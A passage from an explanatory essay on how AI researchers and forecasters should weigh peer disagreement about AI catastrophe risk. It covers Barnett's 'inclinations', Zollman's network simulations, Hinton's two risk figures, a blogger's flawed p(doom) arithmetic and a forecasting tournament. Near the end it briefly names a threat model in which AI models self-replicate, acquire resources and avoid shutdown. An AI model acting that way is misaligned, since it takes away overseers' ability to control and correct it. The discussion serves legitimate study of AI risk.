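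By Barnett's figures, the team scores 92.8% whether Ash votes for her own answer or copies Violet, as long as the other three vote for their own answers. The score drops when a second player also copies Violet, because Violet's answer then has three votes and always wins.

If Violet is a little less reliable, Ash has a positive reason to vote for *p*. Suppose Violet is right 85% of the time. Ash should then think *p* is 35% likely, but 61% likely if the other members' votes are tied. She should vote for *p* even though she thinks it is probably false, because her vote matters only in a tie, and in that case *p* is probably true.

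| Violet's accuracy | Accuracy of each of the others | All vote for themselves | Only Ash copies Violet | All copy Violet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 75% | 91.8% | 90.0% | 85% |
| 90% | 75% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 90% |
| 99% | 60% | 81.7% | 92.9% | 99% |

Barnett agrees that Ash should defer in the case shown in the last row. Even when the others are tied, her answer has only about a 2% chance of being right.

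AI researchers can't tell which row describes them, since nobody has a track record of predicting whether AI causes a catastrophe. If none of them is more accurate than the rest, voting independently looks better still, because the majority vote of five players who are each right 75% of the time is right 90% of the time. But this assumes that each player does better than a coin toss. If each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right 41% of the time. On a question this unfamiliar, it is hard to rule out that researchers do worse than a coin toss.

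### What an inclination is

Ash's team needs a rule under which she votes for *p*. The rule that works is to vote according to one's own assessment of the *core evidence*, here the logic problem itself, and to set aside the *testimonial evidence*, meaning what other people think. Barnett calls the resulting judgment an *inclination*, which is the same thing as an independent impression. "Vote for the answer you are most certain of" fails because, after seeing Violet's answer, Ash is more certain of not-*p*. "Vote for the answer you were most certain of at first" fails if she sees Violet's sheet before starting on the problem.

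An inclination is different from a belief about what the core evidence supports, though the two are easy to confuse. The core evidence in a logic problem supports whichever answer is correct, and Ash thinks Violet's answer is probably correct. So Ash should believe that the core evidence probably supports not-*p*, even though she gets *p* whenever she works through it.

A survey about AI could therefore miss people's inclinations even if it told them to set aside their colleagues' opinions. If it asked how likely the arguments make catastrophe, a researcher who suspects her colleagues have judged the arguments better might give a figure closer to theirs than to her own. The survey has to ask how likely catastrophe seems to her when she works through the arguments herself.

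An inclination also isn't a counterfactual belief, which is what someone would believe if she had only the core evidence. Barnett imagines that Ash always looks at her teammates' answers unless she is alone, and that when alone she is too anxious to solve anything. If she had only the core evidence, she would have no answer, yet she is now inclined towards *p*. We could ask instead what she would believe if she had only the core evidence and reasoned perfectly, but she would then believe whatever the evidence supports, which brings back the earlier problem.

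Barnett himself considers an inclination to be a conditional judgment. Such judgments usually add a supposition to what one knows, but this one takes some evidence away. Jurors do something similar when a judge tells them to ignore a video the police obtained illegally. They can say what the remaining evidence suggests to them while privately sure of the opposite.

Learning of a disagreement can still change someone's inclination if it leads her to see a mistake for herself. If Ash rechecks her work because of Violet's answer and finds a mistake, her inclination changes. If she concludes only that she has probably made a mistake somewhere, her credence changes but her inclination doesn't.

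Inclinations can also be more or less rational. Suppose Ash reasons soundly, but Jet, an equally good player, makes a mistake and reaches the opposite answer. Both then retreat to a credence of one half. If Jet came to believe that Ash had only guessed, he would go back to his wrong answer. So two researchers who have both moved to 15% may still differ in how well they have reasoned, and it's worth finding out why each started where they did.

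Barnett doesn't think people should set aside every reason to doubt themselves. Someone on an admissions committee who learns that she favours male applicants should correct for this in her own assessment. Similarly, an AI researcher who knows that vivid stories sway her too much should correct for that before reporting her impression. Barnett treats disagreement differently because, if everyone took it fully into account, they would all end up suspending judgment. The group would then lose its variety of views, which needn't happen when people correct for personal biases.

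### When a camp makes the same mistakes

Voting by inclination helps only if the voters tend to make different mistakes. In Barnett's example of how this can fail, Violet goes wrong only on advanced problems that Ash can't solve either, so Ash never corrects Violet's mistakes and sometimes makes mistakes that Violet doesn't. If that is true of all four weaker players, voting independently lowers the team's accuracy to about 89%, a little worse than copying Violet.

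Or suppose that the four weaker players learned logic from the same textbook. On some share *c* of the problems they all follow its method and reach the same answer, which is right 75% of the time. On the rest they make independent errors. Whenever the four agree, they outvote Violet, so the team's accuracy is

(1 − *c*) × 92.8% + *c* × 75%.

At *c* = 10% this is 91%. When *c* is above about 16%, the team would do better to copy Violet, so a fairly small amount of shared error removes the whole gain from not deferring.

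The members of a camp in the AI risk debate are not independent in the way the logic team's members are. They read many of the same texts, talk to each other and learn which objections their colleagues consider answered. The two clusters of answers in Field's survey are what one would expect if people adopted a camp's opinions as a set, but they could also arise because some of the claims support one another.

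A standard formula gives the effect of correlated errors on an average of people's estimates. If *n* people are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation *ρ*, their average is as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred people's estimates are worth about three independent ones. Nobody can measure *ρ* for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, but a camp's size is probably much weaker evidence than it seems.

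Deference makes this worse. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025), a survey of research on how beliefs spread, illustrates this with a bag that holds mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and announce which colour they think is more common. Suppose you draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out or outweighs your draw. So you say "red" as well, and so does everyone after you. You learned very little from the third person's announcement, because she would have said "red" after almost any draw. Everyone has reasoned correctly, yet the group can agree on the wrong colour even when the combined draws favour the right one.

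Laboratory groups do fail in roughly this way. But some participants go against the earlier answers and announce what their own draw suggests, which gives everyone after them new information. A researcher who reports her own inclination likewise gives her field new information.

Reporting inclinations doesn't remove the errors that come from shared reading, though. Barnett counts arguments as core evidence even when they come from someone else. For example, he is inclined to think large trade deficits are bad for a country. Hearing that economists disagree doesn't change that inclination, but a patient explanation from one of them might. Two AI researchers who learned the same flawed argument from the same essay can therefore set aside each other's opinions and still make the same mistake. Someone who reached a similar conclusion from different evidence would add more than another reader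 of the essay.

### Treating patients and studying drugs

Barnett's clearest example of someone who uses both attitudes is Holly, one of fifty doctors who treat and research an illness. Forty-five think drug X works better, while Holly and four others think drug Y does. In past disputes of this kind, the larger group has been right nine times out of ten, so Holly should give her patients X. But it may make sense for her to study Y, because the doctors could learn less if all fifty studied X, and people may do their best research on the drug that seems best to them.

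An AI researcher separates her working conviction from her action credence in the same way. The separation works neatly for Holly because her patients and her research are separate, but Barnett admits that in real medicine they may not be.

Barnett also describes Gavin, an expert who thinks a policy would do good when most other experts think it would do harm. If Gavin is the governor and can enact the policy alone, he should veto it. If he sits on a committee of experts, he should argue for it. The others may find a flaw in his reasoning, or he may persuade them. If they are good judges of arguments, he is more likely to persuade them when he is right. Barnett leaves open how Gavin should vote in a public referendum.

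The important question seems to be whether anyone can correct Gavin before his view has consequences. A researcher presenting the catastrophe view at a workshop is in the committee member's position. The head of an AI company who decides alone whether to release a system is more like the governor, whichever camp she belongs to.

### Researchers who learn from each other's results

The logic team votes once on a fixed problem, whereas researchers keep gathering evidence, and what they find depends on which ideas they test. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives an example in which four medical researchers put the probability that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two test the new one. Suppose the new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against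 it by chance. If all four hear both results, their probabilities fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody then works on the new treatment, and since studying the old one tells them nothing about the new one, they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen only to about 56%, and she would have tested the new treatment again.

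Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, every researcher saw all the results, while in others the researchers formed a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. The rings were slower but more likely to end up with the better treatment. In later work he found that stubbornness could have the same benefit, since researchers who start with firmer opinions don't all give up on a treatment after a few bad results. Combining the two did harm, because stubborn researchers who hear little from each other may fail to agree even after thousands of experiments. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many ways of helping groups work in the same way, by keeping several solutions under consideration for a while before the group settles on one.

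Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks proved in *The Independence Thesis* (2011) that a method of inquiry can be good for a group and bad for an individual, or the reverse. They call a method good if the chance of choosing the best option approaches 100% as inquiry continues indefinitely. In one of their examples, a researcher tests her favourite theory at the *n*th step with probability 1/*n*, and otherwise works on whichever theory has done best so far. Alone, she may get stuck on a bad theory, because she never tries anything except her favourite and the current leader. But if every theory is somebody's favourite and results spread through the network, each theory is tested enough for everyone to eventually settle on a best one.

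The same paper also describes a method in which a researcher tries fewer new things the more colleagues she has. She may eventually find the best theory if she works alone, but a group of researchers who use this method can settle too early. If each researcher's method would succeed no matter who her colleagues were, however, the group will succeed too.

These theorems are about the very long run, and AI researchers may not have that long. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, are also sceptical of explaining a real group's success by its members' irrationality. They suggest that cases like the marble game are better understood as problems of cooperation. That fits Ash well, since she isn't being irrational when she votes for *p*. She wants the team to win and has worked out how her vote can help.

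### How narrow the effect is

Zollman's simulations made the two options almost equally good, with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model with a wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each. In groups of ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank as groups grew or collected more data in each round. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the better option every time and the fully connected group found it 99.1% of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group.

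Less communication therefore helps only when the group is small, data are scarce and the options are hard to tell apart. Otherwise it only slows the group down. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that we don't know which real communities meet these conditions. Research on AI catastrophe meets some of them, since direct evidence is scarce and rival views often predict the same results from today's systems. The field isn't small, though a particular question may have only a handful of people working on it.

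Even where the effect occurs, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than hiding results. Researchers can share everything and keep investigating both options, or they can demand more data before dropping one. Zollman's researchers always work on the option they currently think better, so the less popular option survives only if they miss some evidence or respond to it slowly. A researcher who separates her working conviction from her action credence can hear all the results, let her credence fall to 46% and keep testing the new treatment. If the next two results are as favourable as the first two were unfavourable, all four researchers will return to their original credences.

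But in Zollman's example, testing the new treatment means giving some patients a treatment she thinks is probably worse. An AI researcher who works from the view that advanced systems will stay under control has a similar problem if she can test that view only by releasing one. She can keep her working conviction and her action credence apart much more easily if she can test the view on a contained system first.

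## Geoffrey Hinton's two estimates of the risk

On Barnett's logic team, each player announces the answer she reached herself and keeps her considered opinion for bets. Geoffrey Hinton does nearly the opposite when journalists ask him about AI. He gives them an estimate of the risk that he has already adjusted for the views of people who disagree with him, and he seldom mentions his own, much higher estimate.

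Geoffrey Hinton gave two estimates of the existential threat from AI in a question-and-answer session with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which published the recording on 27 June 2024. About 38 minutes in, he says, "I actually think that the risk is more than 50%." He says he doesn't usually give this figure because other people think the risk is lower, and that a plausible figure taking into account the views of everybody he knows would be 10 to 20%.

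That is a large concession. Suppose his colleagues' average estimate is 5%, the median in the survey by Grace and her co-authors. If he takes a weighted average of that and his own 50%, he must give his own view a weight of only 22% to reach 15%. But if he counted himself as one expert among hundreds, the average would stay close to 5%. So either the people he knows are more worried than those surveyed, or he trusts his own judgment more than most people's.

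It isn't entirely clear what Hinton's two numbers represent. The higher one may be his independent impression, and the lower one what he believes after considering other people's views. Or he may believe the higher one and give the lower one out of courtesy to people who disagree. His phrase "I actually think" suggests the second reading, but he also calls the lower range plausible, which suggests he believes it. The first reading fits slightly better, though people answering questions aloud rarely choose their words with this distinction in mind.

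### The figure that newspapers repeated

Hinton was at first reluctant to give a number. When an interviewer asked him in early 2023 how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he laughed and said it was somewhere between 0 and 100 percent. According to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*, he added only that it was "not inconceivable". Later that year, after leaving Google, he began putting the chance at about 10 percent.

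In December 2024, BBC Radio 4 asked Hinton whether anything had changed since his one-in-ten estimate. "Not really," he said, and gave 10 to 20%. The programme's guest editor, the former chancellor Sajid Javid, remarked that he was going up, and Hinton answered, "If anything." Macao News was among the outlets that reported this as a rise, in *AI's 'godfather' thinks a catastrophe in next 30 years has become more likely* (2024). But Hinton had given the same range six months earlier as a summary of what he and the people he knew thought, so the reported rise was little evidence that his own view of the danger had changed.

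Two weeks before METR published its recording, BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024) reported his estimate of an even chance that AI becomes cleverer than people. This is easy to mistake for his risk estimate of above 50%, but an AI could outsmart humanity without destroying it.

The lower range was still the one being cited in September 2026, when a leading alignment researcher at Anthropic said there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) pointed out that famous people had said similar things for years, and cited Hinton's 10 to 20%. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Hinton told the BBC 10% "seems a not unreasonable estimate". *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that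 he thought 1% would be a silly answer and that nobody knows how to work out a sensible one. He also said the danger might now be ten years away or less, whereas he had once thought it was 30 to 50 years away.

The figure above 50% circulated mainly on internet forums about AI risk, where readers shared the recording. Anyone who followed only the news would have concluded that Hinton put the risk at 10 or 20% based on his own reading of the arguments.

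In October 2026 Hinton described the number differently again, after Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that it was based on neither science nor research. Hinton replied in the *Guardian* that he wasn't predicting anything. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) quotes him as saying that he only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also joined 400 scientists that month in calling for a global body to contain AI.

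This partly concedes Huang's point. If Hinton picks a number for its effect on listeners, it doesn't belong in an average with other people's forecasts. But his argument about the car doesn't depend on the exact figure, because nobody would get into a car with a 50% chance of rolling over either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger version of the argument in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think even 5% would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field. Someone who agrees with them can ignore the gap between Hinton's numbers, but it matters to an official deciding how many years of medical progress to give up for extra safety.

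### Impressions and beliefs on the forums

The people who shared the recording already had terms for the distinction Hinton was making. Writers on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, had for years distinguished independent impressions from all-things-considered beliefs. In a 2017 essay, Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has worked on biosecurity, similarly contrasted his credence "by my lights" with his credence "all things considered".

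Not everyone keeps to the distinction. An Alignment Forum user asked whether people's p(doom) numbers are "inside views" or "betting odds". Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that he gives his independent impression, and that his all-things-considered belief is much the same. Another reader took "betting odds" literally and objected that nobody should bet on doom at any odds, because a winner wouldn't be alive to collect. The questioner explained that he meant a person's actual belief after taking other people's opinions into account.

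"Inside view" is also a confusing term, because forecasters use it for a judgment based on the details of a case rather than on how often similar things have happened. In 2022 Neel Nanda, then a researcher at Anthropic, used it in the forums' sense when advising newcomers. He meant a clear argument that leads from reasonable premises to a conclusion, such as that AI safety is worth working on, without relying on anyone's authority.

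When Nanda entered the field, people told him he needed to form an inside view. He took this to mean that he had to work out for himself whether AI was dangerous and which research would help before taking his first permanent job, and the pressure nearly made him leave. Instead he did three internships, took a job studying the inner workings of neural networks, and found that his views developed as he worked. He tells newcomers that they can act without an inside view, and that some people never need one.

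He sees four reasons to form an independent view. It might be more accurate than deferring, but he doubts this, since he can easily find people who are cleverer than he is and have thought about the question for longer. It helps the community, because people who only repeat each other can all make the same mistake. But the benefits that matter most to him are motivation and better research. Researchers make many small choices every day, and they choose better when they have a picture of the problem to guide them.

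Nanda illustrates the last point with ten good researchers who all believe different things. He might give each a 10% chance of being right, but he would get more done by picking one at random and fully adopting that person's views. This assumes that a researcher's full effort on one view achieves more than ten times what a tenth of that effort would. That is plausible for one person's working life, because much research skill comes from working on one thing in depth. Among Kitcher's chemists, by contrast, each extra person on a method added less than the one before. The two patterns are compatible, since each researcher can concentrate on one view while the community spreads itself over many.

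For big decisions, though, Nanda defers a lot and uses his all-things-considered view, which he expects to be more accurate. He came to separate his working conviction from the credence that guides these decisions mostly because he needed to get work done.

### Counting the same opinion twice

Nanda tells people which of his beliefs rest on deference, because otherwise readers may count the same opinion more than once. If three experts' independent impressions of the risk are 60%, 15% and 3%, a reader who weights them equally should arrive at the mean, 26%, but she can only average the numbers they report.

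| What the three report | The reader's average |
| --- | --- |
| All report impressions: 60%, 15%, 3% | 26% |
| The first reports the mean: 26%, 15%, 3% | 15% |
| The third reports the mean: 60%, 15%, 26% | 34% |
| All report the mean: 26%, 26%, 26% | 26% |

If only the most worried expert defers, as Hinton does, the reader's estimate falls to about 15%. That expert's 26% is already an equal average of all three experts' impressions, so when the reader averages it with the other two experts' estimates, his impression gets a weight of one ninth and each of the others gets four ninths. If only the least worried expert defers, the reader's estimate rises instead.

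The last row gives the right average, but the reader can no longer see the disagreement. When three people each say 26%, they seem to have studied the problem separately and agreed, so she may think the number is much firmer than it is. She also can't ask the first expert what he has seen that the third has not, because she doesn't know that they differ.

Labels would solve most of this problem, and the better practice is to give both numbers, as Hinton once did. But labels wouldn't solve all of it. Nanda points out that his own inside view still includes a good deal of deference to others, for example about whether present methods will lead to human-level AI at all. Different people's sincere independent impressions can therefore share some of the same borrowed opinions.

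Deference may lower public estimates of the risk more than it raises them. 凤凰网 also quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose cautious words for the press to sound reasonable, and that he heard the same people express fear in private. This is one former employee's account, but if he is right, a reader who averages public statements will get too low an estimate, even before allowing for anyone's disagreement.

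### How modest to be before acting

Hinton gives the lower number in public. Lewis's 2017 essay, *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty*, contains perhaps the fullest argument on the forums that would support acting on it too. Lewis starts from the conciliationist's point about the restaurant bill, that being one of two equally good judges is no reason to favour your own answer, and extends it to cases with many judges or with some who are better than you.

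Lewis also argues against looking at the arguments again and concluding that the experts have got them wrong. The experts' opinions already take those arguments into account, so someone who moves towards the experts and then back because the arguments still strike her as strong has counted the arguments twice. He doesn't mind people developing and defending their impressions, which is how a community finds new arguments, as long as they don't confuse an impression with what they should believe.

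A modest person will reach very different numbers depending on whom she defers to, and choosing whom to defer to is difficult, as is deciding who counts as a peer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting events) put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.4%. Experts on AI gave higher figures, and people who specialise in AI safety often give much higher ones.

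Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and puts the probability of catastrophe above 95%, argues against this kind of modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book published within weeks of Lewis's essay. He argues that how far to trust an expert consensus depends on whether anyone gains by correcting it. A share price is hard to beat because anyone who spots an error can profit by trading on it, which corrects the price. But nobody could profit that way from correcting the Bank of Japan, and its governors did not suffer personally for being wrong. Yudkowsky therefore felt able to side with the economists who thought the Bank's monetary policy was too tight. Growth improved when new leadership loosened the policy in 2013.

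He also describes his partner's severe winter depression, which ordinary light boxes hadn't cured. He couldn't find any studies of much brighter light, so he filled their home with bulbs, and it seemed to work. If he had assumed that doctors would already have tried anything so simple, he wouldn't have bought the bulbs.

Lewis can accept most of this. Poor incentives are evidence that a group is less reliable, so a modest person can give it less weight. How often people are right when they believe they have found a mistake the experts made is still an empirical question. Yudkowsky's two stories don't settle it, since people remember when they were right. In the Japanese case, he was also choosing between groups of economists, which is closer to what Lewis recommends than to defying everyone.

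The argument from incentives also doesn't favour either side on AI. People at AI companies have money and careers that depend on the view that the danger is manageable, while people at organisations that exist to prevent a catastrophe have careers that depend on the opposite view. An extra hundred light bulbs cost little if they fail, but a government that halts AI on one person's inside view, or races ahead on another's, may not get to try again. Yudkowsky is right that a consensus can deserve little weight, but it doesn't follow that one's own impression deserves much more. His objections don't refute the case for moving some way towards the other side.

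Everett (2015), in *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief*, tries to satisfy both sides of the debate. He compares two contests. In the first, he and his brother race to compute square roots in their heads, and each wins about half the time. When their answers differ, he suspends belief until they check. In the second, he and an old friend from graduate school have argued for decades about knowledge, truth and justice. They also seem evenly matched, yet each still thinks that he is right and that the other is being rather dense.

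Everett thinks both reactions are rational, because two standards govern belief. One, the principle of *probability*, is to believe whatever is most likely on all your evidence, including other people's views. The other, the principle of *autonomy*, is to rely only on the evidence and arguments themselves and ignore the mere chance that others are right. He calls beliefs of the first kind *perceptions* and those of the second *opinions*. The two usually coincide, but they differ when peers disagree, and Everett says there is then no answer to which one a person really believes.

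Everett's best argument is that if only probability counted, a good blackjack player would be rational, but Galileo would not, since he stuck to his theory against most of the authorities of his day. Everett admits that researchers can in principle explore ideas they doubt, and that people in industry and medicine often do. But he thinks philosophers and scientific revolutionaries need to believe what they defend, because few of them are good enough actors to seem sincere for years otherwise, and fewer would put up with ridicule for an idea they doubted.

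Everett's view seems to let people contradict themselves. He replies that each set of beliefs is internally consistent, and accepts the drawback that "belief" now has two meanings. The betting argument against having two credences doesn't apply to his view, because only perceptions guide bets. He says that someone whose life depends on a disputed fact should give her peers' testimony about as much weight as her own prior view. But if an opinion never guides a bet, it is unclear what calling it a belief adds. Barnett's inclination together with Fleisher's endorsement would serve the same purpose in research without requiring anyone to believe two conflicting things.

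AI catastrophe has features of both contests. As with knowledge and justice, nobody has a track record, and arguing for decades may be the only way to make progress. But people also have to make high-stakes decisions now that depend on the answer. Here Everett's theory has the same implication as Lewis's. Hinton could hold the opinion that the risk exceeds 50% while perceiving it as 10 to 20%, and on Everett's account he should act on the perception.

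### The estimate that fell from 37.5% to 3.38%

Even someone who has decided to be modest has to turn an impression into a number to act on, and this is easy to do badly. *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025) is an unusually useful example because the blogger Liam Robins showed all his working. He started with a list of eleven claims that would each undermine the case for catastrophe, such as that human-level AI isn't coming soon. The list came from Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast on the subject. Robins gave each claim a probability and combined them into an inside-view estimate of about 31%, which he soon revised to 37.5%.

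That seemed far too high to him, so he multiplied it by three correction factors. One, of 0.75, was for all the earlier predictions of doom that had failed. Another, of 0.2, was for superforecasters, who in a 2023 study had put the risk at 0.12%. The last, of 0.6, was because AI developers and senior officials didn't seem worried. The result was

37.5% × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 3.38%.

A year later he withdrew it. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) calls the method "completely wrong" and says it had led him to cut the estimated risk by more than a factor of ten.

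Part of the problem was that Robins misapplied his corrections, which he called Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. It should multiply the odds of the claim, but Robins multiplied the probability. By that method, a factor of 3 would turn a probability of 50% into 150%. The correct calculation converts 37.5% to odds of 3 to 5, or 0.6, and multiplies by the three factors to get 0.054, which is a probability of 5.1%. The difference between odds and percentages came up when Robins appeared on Shapira's podcast. Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles at the End* lists a segment on why going from 3% to 8%, which nearly triples the odds, is a bigger change than it looks.

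The factors also overlap, which is a bigger problem. Multiplying them is valid only if each piece of evidence is independent of the others, given whether or not catastrophe is coming. But superforecasters know that earlier predictions of doom were wrong and that AI companies are carrying on, and their low estimates presumably reflect both facts already. If so, Robins should have applied only the 0.2, which would have given him 10.7%. He double counted evidence, like the reader who averages Hinton's adjusted figure with everyone else's.

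Applying a fixed factor is also a poor way to defer to somebody. If Robins had started at 0.12%, the same figure as the superforecasters, the factor would have cut his estimate to about 0.02%, five times lower than theirs. That could be right if he and they had reached the same figure from separate evidence, but they had mostly considered the same arguments. The organisers of the 2023 study had also picked those forecasters for their scepticism about AI risk, as one reader pointed out under his post, so the group was a poor guide to what superforecasters in general thought.

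Robins's reasons for the withdrawal are mostly about whom he had trusted. He no longer thinks failed prophecies by cranks and zealots are much evidence about a warning from leading scientists. He also thinks he misread the silence of AI developers. They might have kept building because they thought the benefits were worth the danger, or because no company could stop alone. By July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the American government to help pace progress.

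He now takes a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on superforecasters, whose median for a catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%, and 40% on his own inside view, which has risen to 42.22%:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

This method can't move his estimate past those of the people he defers to, and it counts each opinion once. But he admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary, and so is the decision to average probabilities. If he had averaged the logarithms of the odds with the same weights, he would have got 4.9%, close to what his old method gives with the arithmetic corrected. The change of method also accounts for nearly all of the rise, since the new formula would have turned his old inside view of 37.5% into 15.5%. Because he published his impression as well as the final number, anyone who prefers a different weight or kind of average can redo the calculation.

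## Two groups of forecasters who argued at length and barely moved

The 0.12% that Robins took from superforecasters was their side's median after two months of arguing with people who put the risk more than a hundred times higher. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, just after GPT-4 came out. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

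In the institute's large forecasting tournament the year before, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers thought the participants hadn't talked for long enough, or that the experts included too few people who could explain the case for worry. So the institute picked 22 people for a longer, better-organised discussion.

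Eleven of the participants were sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had given good reasons for their forecasts. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the institute expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. It found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The study is a poor guide to how often discussion changes minds in general, because the institute recruited people because they disagreed, and the sceptics had already been through one round of persuasion. It is more useful for judging whether further discussion helps people who are already far apart.

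The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that kept either the human population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

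| Risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small movement had little to do with the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously, which they could have learned without the debate. The sceptics moved in both directions. One thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. This meant the forecast was already too low, so the sceptic multiplied it by ten. The change follows the rule Dorst starts from, that a credence should equal one's expectation of one's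 later credence.

### Four explanations of the gap

To check whether the two groups had misunderstood each other, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone at the end for the best arguments on both sides. The concerned participants described the sceptical case much as the sceptics did: many things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. The sceptics described the concerned case about as well. This is moderate evidence against misunderstanding, though a person can summarise an argument correctly without seeing why anyone finds it convincing.

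Another possibility is that they expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, learning what happened should narrow their disagreement. The participants and staff proposed about 250 questions that could be settled by 2030. For the most promising ones, everyone estimated the chance of the event and the chance of catastrophe if it occurred. The best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. On this question, the middle pair of opponents was a sceptic and a concerned participant, whom the report calls Blake and Yael.

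| | Blake | Yael |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of such a finding | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Risk if the finding comes | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% |

Their gap of 22.7 percentage points would grow to about 30 if METR found these abilities and shrink to about 19 if it didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's two forecasts into a 22.17% chance of the finding, and calculated that the gap would shrink to 21.48 points on average, which is a reduction of about 5%. (They measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale. A plain weighted average of the two gaps gives 21.7.)

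Yael can't expect the answer to lower her own estimate, because 0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% is 22.9%, her starting estimate. The gap is expected to narrow because the finding is less likely under the combined forecast than under hers. The two would converge mostly because Yael would become less worried as years passed without the finding, while Blake's estimate would hardly change in either case.

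Five per cent is a small effect for the best of so many questions. Several surprises together might have a larger effect, but the participants made forecasts for only one event at a time. Many of the most debated events, such as faster American economic growth, made no difference to the median person in either group.

Of the questions for 2030, each group would have learned most from whether people it already trusted had changed their minds. The concerned participants cared about the views of Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, who research AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If at least three of the five halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question wouldn't have changed their estimates at all. One explained that these researchers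 seem to think very differently, so a change in their views might be no reason to follow them. The sceptics would have paid more attention to superforecasters. This is a difficulty for conciliationism, the view that people should move towards their peers' opinions, because each group mostly declined to treat the other's authorities as peers.

The groups were much closer about the distant future. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the median date by which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned. The institute asked about a set of bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low wellbeing. The sceptics gave a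 30% chance of at least one of these within a thousand years, and the concerned group 40%. So a sceptic who forecast 0.12% by 2100 didn't necessarily think AI was safe, and several called their own estimates worryingly high.

Some of the disagreement was about how to reason rather than about AI. Teshi, a concerned participant, pointed out that sceptics tend to list the steps needed for human extinction and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same with the steps needed for survival. With five steps at 50% each, the sceptics' method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the other gives 97%. The sceptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Koçak and colleagues point out that the collaboration agrees with their podcast study that the dispute is not mainly moral. But a question of fact takes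 longer to settle when people also disagree about what counts as evidence.

### What forecasters have learned since

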